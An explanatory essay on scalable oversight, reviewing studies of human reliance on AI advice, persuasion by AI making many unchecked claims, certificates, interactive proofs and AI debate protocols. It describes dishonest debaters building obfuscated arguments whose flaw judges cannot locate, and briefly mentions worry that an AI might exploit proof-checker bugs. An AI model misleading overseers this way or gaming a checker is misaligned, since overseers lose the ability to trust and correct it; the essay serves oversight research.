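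A more important limit for oversight is that the flags and notes appeared only on misleading posts, so trusting them was always right. Drolsbach and colleagues therefore show that giving reasons makes a correct warning more effective, but not that it helps people reject an incorrect one. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a mistaken note would also be more convincing than a mistaken flag.

Another experiment, by Kankham and Hou, came closer to comparing an explanation with other material on the subject. As *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* describes it, some people saw a community note beside a misleading post and others saw links to related news articles. Both groups were less likely to believe the post than people who saw neither. Notes worked better against positive rumours, and articles worked better against negative ones.

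### Facts that nobody checks

If people respond well to facts, anyone who wants to persuade them has a reason to supply more factual claims, true or not. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with the position before and after the conversation.

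The researchers randomly assigned the model one of several strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or providing information. Providing information worked best, moving people 10.6 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in how persuasive the models were, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

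When models made more claims, those claims were often less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies. The share that fact-checking rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30% were inaccurate.

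The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conversations, there was also no sign that inaccurate claims persuaded people more than accurate ones. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims.

That is still a problem for an overseer. False claims were apparently as persuasive as true ones, so people weren't filtering them out. Conversations averaged nine minutes, so 25 claims left only about 20 seconds for each, including the time to read and reply. The claims had the form of evidence, but in practice people took the model's word for them, like a judge in consultancy who has no quotation checker.

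The experiment measured changes in political opinion, which can't be marked right or wrong, so it doesn't show that people ended up with worse judgements. Most of the claims were accurate, and some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. The researchers also didn't vary the number of claims independently of the other things a strategy changed.

A follow-up strengthens the evidence that volume matters to persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders and found that the number of checkable claims accounted for much of the AI's advantage. Human persuaders who made more claims also persuaded people more. When the researchers restricted how much text the AI could produce, its persuasiveness fell to human levels.

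## AI advice in other human decisions

In fact-checking, adding an AI's conclusion and reasons to its evidence helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. Researchers have studied AI advice on many other decisions, from diagnosing disease to predicting house prices. Most of their experiments compare advice with and without an explanation, and only a few give people evidence without a verdict.

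### People with AI, compared with either alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. To combine results from tasks with different scoring systems, the paper used Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

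People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, as the first row of the table shows:

| Results included | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
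| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Two of the pooled results illustrate the last two rows. When identifying birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, that is discouraging for scalable oversight, where the AI is usually better at the task.

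Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering newer systems. They had AI agents find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. As before, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results included a score for AI alone.

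This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But the explanations may not have helped people catch mistakes. The AI usually outperformed people on decision tasks, so anything that made people accept its advice more often would have raised their scores. The analysis is also exploratory, and studies with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

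### Explanations that persuade either way

An average effect near zero can hide two effects that cancel out. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked for this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by choosing examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Earlier studies had mostly used a much more accurate AI, which makes blind acceptance of its advice look like good judgement.

The researchers recruited 1,626 people, though many failed the screening test. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short argument written by a person for the logic questions.

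On the beer reviews, unaided people scored 82%. With the AI's answer and confidence, they scored 89%, which was also better than the AI alone. With an explanation added, they scored 88%, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people with an explanation did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong.

The book reviews were a partial exception, since people with an explanation caught slightly more of the AI's mistakes. Most of those mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Bansal and colleagues think participants saw the AI make obvious errors and learned to rely on it less.

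Better explanations didn't solve the problem. Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than the AI's own. In another version, the AI also argued for its second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they still had to find the right answer, and their overall accuracy didn't rise.

Feedback might teach people which explanations to believe. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each decision. When people had explanations but no feedback, they did worse with the AI than the better of the two, person or AI, did alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better than either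 alone (g = 0.30), though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

None of those studies varied the feedback, so something else about them could explain the difference. People in Bansal and colleagues' study got feedback after every item and did just as well without explanations. Still, the loss without feedback is a reason for caution in AI oversight, where feedback can be scarce.

### The cost of checking

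People may also accept bad advice because checking it is too much work. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. An explanation gives them no new reason to check if reading it takes about as much effort as doing the task.

The researchers tested this with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit out of four, and a simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first of five studies, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggestion. The rest also saw a highlighted path to that exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could discover the mistake.

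The mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. When people saw only the AI's suggested answer, they accepted more wrong answers as the mazes got harder. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in the two smaller sizes, but in the largest, it led people to accept fewer wrong answers. Tracing a highlighted path through a large maze is faster than solving the maze.

In the later studies, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow, such as a path drawn on the maze instead of a list of directions like "left, up, right". They also accepted fewer when a correct answer paid more.

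The mazes are an unusually favourable case because a wrong suggestion always came with a visible fault. But an AI that gives a wrong answer about the law can support it with an argument that has no obvious flaw.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only as far as it makes an answer easier to verify, and they compared this idea with 29 sets of published results. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanation didn't let people verify the answer. People with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone in only three of these 24, and in those three they did equally well without the explanation. In the other five sets, which include the mazes, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and people with the AI did better than either alone.

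The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted studies whose results were already known, and whether an explanation "enables verification" is partly a matter of opinion. Whether it does also depends on the question. A path that reaches the exit of a maze proves that there is a way out, but a path that hits a wall doesn't prove that there is none. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to one of them is little help, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest path to each.

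Even a poor adviser can be useful if people can tell when it is right. Suppose an AI identifies only 10% of images correctly, but people can always tell which ones. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone could accept those answers and judge the rest with the same accuracy, for a total of 82%. The gain is small, but the AI's many errors do no harm beyond the time spent rejecting them.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

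Another approach is to make people think before the advice can influence them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several designs that they call cognitive forcing. In one, people decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. In others, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or ask for it.

These designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing a suggestion and an explanation. But Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that people also became less willing to accept correct suggestions. Their overall performance didn't change significantly, and they gave the lowest ratings to the designs they performed best with. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a similar design might give the least help to the overseers who need it most.

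The trade-off isn't surprising, because someone who decides before seeing the AI's answer is less likely to fix on it but has no new information for judging whether it is right.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that for many important decisions, AI should give evidence for and against each option instead of a recommendation, and let the person choose which options to explore. He calls this "evaluative AI".

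His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as plausible. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itching and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can do the same for the other two diagnoses and then decide.

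Miller mainly argues that good decision-makers already work like this. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees formed an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. An ordinary explanation doesn't help with that, because it mostly gives reasons for the AI's own answer.

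He accepts that people who ignore explanations may also ignore this evidence, and that using it will probably take more effort. He recommends it for fairly important, infrequent decisions. The tool still makes some judgements for the doctor, since highlighting three diagnoses amounts to a verdict that the other four are unlikely.

#### Weighing each piece of evidence

One way to produce such evidence is to calculate how strongly each fact supports each option. For an option h and a fact x, the weight of evidence is:

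weight = log [P(x if h is true) / P(x if h is false)]

The weight is positive if the fact is more likely when h is true than when h is false, negative if it is less likely, and zero if it is equally likely either way. Weights can be added because they are logarithms.

Suppose a third of the houses in a town are expensive, and we want to know whether a particular house is one of them. The house is new, as are 60% of expensive houses and 20% of the others. The ratio of those percentages is 3, and its base-2 logarithm gives a weight of about +1.6. The house also has no fireplace, like 20% of expensive houses and 40% of the others. That ratio is one half, which gives a weight of −1. The weights add up to about +0.6, so together the two facts slightly favour "expensive".

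The odds that the house is expensive are 1 to 2 before taking either fact into account. Multiplying them by 3 and then by one half gives odds of 0.75 to 1, or a probability of about 43%. Together, the two facts make it more likely that the house is expensive, but it is still more likely not to be.

Adding the weights is valid only if the facts are independent within each group of houses. If new houses rarely have fireplaces whatever their price, the missing fireplace adds almost no evidence once we know the house is new, and the sum counts too much against the house.

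An overseer can see that a house is new but usually can't check that newness deserves a weight of +1.6, because that number comes from the model's training data. The weights are therefore closer to small verdicts than to evidence the overseer can inspect. If the options are equally likely at the outset, anyone who picks the one with the highest total will usually choose what the AI would have recommended.

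#### An experiment in its favour

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea with 302 people, who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Everyone saw six facts about each house. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the weights behind it. A second group saw the same weights without being told which price range they referred to. A third saw the weights for all three price ranges and no prediction.

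The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. They scored people's stated probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability and the truth. A score of zero is perfect, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. In the second and third groups, where people never saw the prediction, "accepted" and "rejected" mean only that they happened to agree or disagree with it.

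| What people saw | Accepted wrong predictions | Rejected right predictions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction and its weights | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 |
| The same weights, unlabelled | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 |
| Weights for every price range | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 |

The third group had a significantly better Brier score than the other two, and all three took about the same time. The third group agreed with the AI less often than the first did, by about 21 percentage points when the AI was wrong and about 7 when it was right. If those rates held for a more accurate AI, hiding the prediction would stop helping once the AI was right about 76% of the time. That threshold could be lower, because people who reject a wrong prediction may still choose another wrong price. The fuller report in DeepMind's fact-checking study had a similar break-even point.

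In a second experiment, Le and colleagues had 95 other people do the same task and explain each choice in writing. Those who saw the weights for every price range referred to them more often than people in the other groups, who relied more on what they already knew about houses. Some also noticed when two price ranges had almost equal support, which a single prediction would not have shown.

For one house, however, the weights clearly favoured a medium price when the true price was high, and all the participants chose medium. Removing the recommendation did not protect them, because the weights misled them in the same direction.

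#### An experiment that found no gain

Le and colleagues had no unaided group, so they couldn't tell whether any of the three kinds of help was better than none. Kornowicz (2024) included an unaided group in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. In his experiment, 375 people in Germany read 20 facts about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. The AI, a simple statistical model, was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool.

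Of the five groups, the one closest to Miller's proposal could press one button to see the evidence that someone had a high income and another to see the evidence against. The evidence consisted of the facts that had pushed the model's estimate up or down, shown as a chart and in words.

| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
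| No help | 0.200 | 41 |
| The estimate and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant, so the last group's poor average may be due to chance. But all three groups with evidence took significantly longer than the unaided group, with no measurable benefit.

In the group that could request evidence, 63% opened the evidence on both sides for all four people, usually within a few seconds of each other. Kornowicz concludes that participants engaged with the evidence only superficially. When explaining their decisions, 55% of the group mentioned at least one fact about the individuals, compared with 92% of those who had no AI. Participants may have relied on the AI for some of their thinking even though it recommended nothing.

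Each person made only four decisions and got no feedback until the end, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. The two experiments also differed in their tasks and in how they displayed the evidence. But Fok and Weld's argument would predict little benefit here, because knowing that someone's age raised the model's estimate doesn't help anyone verify what that person earns.

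### Growing surer of a wrong answer

A well-known early result in scalable oversight seemed more encouraging. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who answered difficult questions while talking to an unreliable chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. The researchers suggested that participants succeeded partly by questioning the model closely.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of people answering questions from MMLU, an exam-style test of factual knowledge. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

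Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the chatbot alone, even if the person never detects a mistake in the chatbot's reasoning. In a hypothetical example, a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, scoring 55% on average. The chatbot has a 70% chance of being right on any question. If the person answers what they know and defers on everything else, they score 82% on average.

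The method helps little when the questions get harder. If the same person knows only 5% of the answers, they score 71.5%, which is hardly better than copying the chatbot. An overseer of very capable AI would also know few of the answers.

The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern. The strategy also can't explain Bowman and colleagues' results on QuALITY, the reading-comprehension questions used in many debate experiments. Nobody could know those answers in advance, and the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy on those questions. This doubt also affects Fok and Weld's argument, since this experiment is one of their five successes.

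In the first of their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could talk to it freely were right 69% of the time, which was significantly lower. Those who also read an argument for each option were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

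The main experiment gave people much more time and access to outside evidence. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants first stated how likely each of two answers was. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was right most of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. Half of the participants also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

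GPT-4 answered about 75% of the questions correctly. After doing research, participants were right about 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so they would have done as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer.

When GPT-4 was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident again after searching online. Their confidence rose less than it did when GPT-4 was right, so searching had some value, but on average it made them more confident in a wrong answer on the questions where they most needed help. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

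The participants' written comments suggest a reason. Many had looked for something that contradicted GPT-4, found nothing, and took that as support. This is reasonable only for someone who would probably have found a contradiction if one existed. Finding no problem is therefore useful evidence for a surgeon but very weak evidence for a beginner who doesn't know which complication to look up.

The list of research questions should have helped with this, but it wasn't good enough. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. DeepMind's fact-checking assistant supplied quotations instead of questions.

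Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Their design can't fully separate this from other causes, because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before searching. If GPT-4's mistakes were common misconceptions, people might have found the same wrong answers online without it. A third group that searched before seeing GPT-4's answer would show how much of the false confidence came from that answer.

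## Checking an answer the overseer could not have produced

The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment struggled partly because they had to find the evidence themselves. An overseer may also be unable to derive an answer because it depends on an idea they would never have had. But someone who can neither find the evidence nor derive the answer may still be able to check the answer.

Suppose an AI says that 8,051 is not prime. Finding a factor by hand takes a while, because the smallest one above 1 is 83. If the AI adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone who can multiply can confirm it in a minute. The pair of factors is a certificate, meaning a record that lets someone check a claim by a fixed procedure far more easily than they could establish it on their own.

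If an AI wants the overseer to believe that 8,051 isn't prime, the overseer can learn nothing from its assertion alone. But if 8,051 were prime, the AI couldn't supply two smaller whole numbers that multiply to it. Not supplying factors is much weaker evidence that the number is prime, because the AI may have failed to find them.

### Proof by questioning

An overseer can test some claims by asking questions, even without a certificate to read. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe an interactive proof as an exchange in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. Here the prover would be the AI and the verifier the overseer. The exchange needs two properties:

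- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can get the verifier to accept it.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier will very probably reject it, whatever the prover does.

In a standard illustration, a colour-blind overseer has two balls that look identical to them. An assistant says that one is red and the other green. The overseer hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The assistant can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but if the balls are identical it can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. After ten correct answers, the overseer has good reason to believe that the balls differ, even though they can't see the difference.

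Computer scientists have proved that a weak verifier can use this kind of questioning to check computations far too long for it to run. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that these results need a mathematically precise task, and fail in general when the computation depends on human judgements, which no formula defines. If an answer rests on 1,000 judgements and changing any one of them would change the answer, a verifier would have to check all 1,000.

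### Why some random checks are much stronger than others

Zhang and colleagues use the example of an AI that produces a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks requirements drawn at random. Suppose the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements. If the same requirement can be drawn more than once, each draw has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the conflict. The organiser would need 59 draws to bring the chance of missing it below 5%, so they would do better to check all 20 requirements once.

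Freivalds' 1977 test also relies on random choices but needs far fewer. Suppose an AI claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, the matrices A and B, gives a third matrix, C. The overseer picks a random list of zeros and ones, t, multiplies B by t, and then multiplies A by the result. They also multiply C by t. If AB = C, the two answers must match.

For a small example, take these matrices, where the AI has written 51 instead of 50 in the last position of C:

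| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| Second row | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 51 |

If t is (0, 1), B times t is (6, 8), and A times that result is (22, 50). But C times t is (22, 51), so the overseer has found an error in C. If t is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43) and the error goes unnoticed. Of the four possible lists of 0s and 1s, two reveal the error.

Each round of the test catches a wrong C at least half the time. If an entry of C is wrong, changing the corresponding number in t from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two answers, so the answers can't match both times. Ten independent rounds therefore miss an error less than 0.1% of the time. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes a billion multiplications, while ten rounds of the test take at most 30 million.

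The two checks differ in how much of the work they cover. Checking one requirement at random tells the overseer nothing about the other 19. Each round of Freivalds' test combines entries from the whole matrix, so a single error anywhere can affect the result, and each round has at least a one-half chance of catching it, however large the matrix is.

Spot checks can also work well if a conclusion is robust, meaning that a few wrong judgements wouldn't change it. Suppose a conclusion would be wrong only if at least 10% of the judgements behind it were wrong. If the conclusion is wrong, 29 random checks have a better than 95% chance of finding a mistake, whether the conclusion rests on 1,000 judgements or a million. Chen and colleagues use robustness to design interactive proofs for tasks that involve human judgement, with one AI instead of two debaters. They suggest that people could make many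 tasks robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

Classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues drop this assumption. In their procedure, a failed check ends the review with a rejection, and the overseer accepts a claim after enough checks have passed. The theory needs three numbers for each check:

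- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the overseer carries out the check correctly. For Freivalds' test, it is one half.
- c is the lowest chance that the overseer carries out the check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest AI supplies what the check needs.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the overseer gets wrong, so its chance of passing a check is 1 − c(1 − q). The overseer starts with a score of 1 and divides it by this probability each time the claim passes. They accept the claim when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk they are willing to take of accepting a false claim.

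The first theorem is that the overseer accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, whatever the AI says and however it adapts to earlier questions. The second is that the overseer accepts a true claim from an honest AI with probability at least the product of a × c over all the rounds, provided the overseer has time for enough rounds to reach the threshold. Neither theorem requires mistakes in different rounds to be independent, as long as the limits hold after any sequence of earlier events.

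Suppose the overseer uses Freivalds' test, carries it out correctly 95% of the time, and always gets what they need from an honest AI:

| Checks that must all pass | Chance of accepting a false claim, at most | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 95.0% |
| 3 | 14.5% | 85.7% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 59.9% |

As in Ought's experiment, wrongful rejections add up when every check has to pass. To be sure of accepting at least 90% of true claims after five checks, the overseer would have to carry out each check correctly about 98% of the time.

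Dividing a review into small checks can still be better than one large check. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a person who checks a matrix product by multiplying the matrices directly accepts a false result up to 6.2% of the time, because the work is difficult and they sometimes get it wrong. Five rounds of Freivalds' test reduce this to 3.3%. But these figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, the 6.2% would fall to 3.4%, and direct multiplication would also lead the person to accept more true results than the five rounds would.

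The conference schedule is a harder case. With 100 requirements and an organiser who checks correctly 90% of the time, it takes 332 passes for the score to reach a 5% risk. The organiser may prefer to follow up suspicious answers, but follow-up questions don't count towards this total under the theory, because the AI could have steered the organiser towards them. If only a fifth of the questions are random, the number of passes rises to 1,663.

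Nobody has measured these numbers for real overseers. The value of c must also allow for an AI that gives accurate answers in a confusing form, so an average success rate with cooperative material isn't enough.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which one AI questioned another without prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. Questioning an AI therefore gives no guarantee unless the questions have a known chance of exposing an error.

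### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Software can check an argument with far fewer mistakes than a person can if the claim and the argument are in a formal language. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no paper for mathematicians to read. Alpöge released the proof as code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

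In Lean, only a small program called the kernel has to be right. It checks that each step of a proof follows from definitions, axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, regardless of who wrote the proof or how they found it. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, so people also run important proofs through separately written checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, which led some people to worry that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a valid proof. He hasn't seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to.

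Breitner had just written a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that con-leche accepted the exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a large computer. Another independent checker took about 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the day after the release (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

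#### What people still had to read

No proof-checking kernel can determine whether a formal statement means what its readers think it means. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, a demonstration by the pseudonymous writer Sonny, presents seven tiny Lean files, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Some rely on an added assumption or a skipped check, which software can detect. But three of the seven use misleading definitions or types and pass every automated kernel check. A person has to read the statements and the definitions behind them to catch these three.

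For the Riemann hypothesis, that statement is very short. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. A reader also has to confirm that "zeta function" has its usual meaning. The definition and statement come from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described them more than a year before the proof appeared. Alpöge and Claude therefore couldn't have made the problem easier by wording it differently.

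Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement, and an audit found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The 17 million lines contain many other definitions, but nobody had to read them to trust the result. Once the kernel has accepted every step, an odd definition in the middle can't make the final statement false.

A project that only includes some Lean code offers much less assurance. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. About 45% came with Lean code, but for many of those, nobody had yet systematically tested whether the code proved what the paper claimed.

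The certificate also didn't explain the proof. Two days after the release, Rubinstein (2026) published a 265-page working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright. Mathematicians could therefore be sure the theorem was true well before they could follow the argument.

This is close to the best an overseer could hope for, and it was possible because people could state the question exactly. Most tasks people give an AI are harder to specify. For example, a formal proof that a scheduling program never double-books a room doesn't guarantee a workable schedule if the user forgot to specify that a speaker can't give two talks at once.

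### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

For questions that people can't formalise, a debate might still reduce a long argument to one small point. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give an example in which one AI writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer says one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system uses a different version. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

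This works only if the reviewer can find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, had people debate physics questions and found that dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that someone made by multiplying two large primes. A quick mathematical test shows that it isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any prime factors can pick a suitable number X and argue:

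1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor of X or above.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that step 1 or step 2 is false but can't reliably say which, because doing so would require the ability to factor the number, which is far too difficult. Splitting the steps into narrower ranges doesn't help. Almost none of the ranges contain a factor, so the dishonest debater will probably be right about whichever one the honest debater challenges.

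Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because the honest debater could explain why factors are so hard to find. The physics arguments were more troublesome. To build one, a debater chooses a supporting claim that sounds reasonable, would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim the same way. After many repetitions, the debater will either be defending something true or have made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

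The judge can't reject arguments for being long, because honest ones can be long too. One honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 parts by the time just one branch reached a claim simple enough to judge. A dishonest opponent can always say that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere, and checking a few steps at random would probably miss a single false one.

A common reason for trusting debate is that a capable opponent would object to anything false. Obfuscation undermines this reason because the opponent objects but can't point to anything the judge can check.

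### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2023, requires one AI to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. A second AI reads the argument and disputes one step. A person then judges only that step, so the number of judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument. For a legal contract, the person might read a few sentences instead of hundreds of pages.

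An honest opponent can find a flaw in such an argument by going through it line by line, which takes about as much work as writing it. The RSA-2048 trick fails because the dishonest debater can no longer just assert that a range contains no factors. They would have to write out a check for every possible factor in the range, and there are far too many to write out.

The method can also handle questions on which people disagree. Suppose an AI reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of a flaw in its methods. It must predict what share of people would agree that the flaw is serious, say three quarters. If the other AI disputes the prediction, human raters judge the study, and the first AI wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. This version assumes that small errors in the predictions don't greatly change the final answer.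 The more sensitive the answer is to these errors, the more human judgements the debate needs.

A larger difficulty is that the full argument has to exist and be short enough to write down. An AI, like an experienced doctor, might recognise the answer from learned patterns without reasoning through steps that a layperson could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument that a person can judge may be far too long for the AI to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short. The theory also assumes that both AIs can predict human judgements very accurately, and that those judgements are a sound standard.

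### Estimating where a flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, changes the opponent's task while trying to keep the advantage of exploring only a small part of a long argument. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that subclaim down further, and the process repeats until the remaining question is simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gains points by correctly identifying which way Bob's estimates are wrong, and Bob loses the same number.

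Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither player knows which. Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller subclaims, he can give each of those a 99% chance, and the likely error falls to 1 point. Alice gains very little, because the confusion she created also keeps her from showing that Bob is wrong. Similarly, in code review, Bob can doubt a program without finding the bug, and Alice has to provide enough tests to overcome his doubts.

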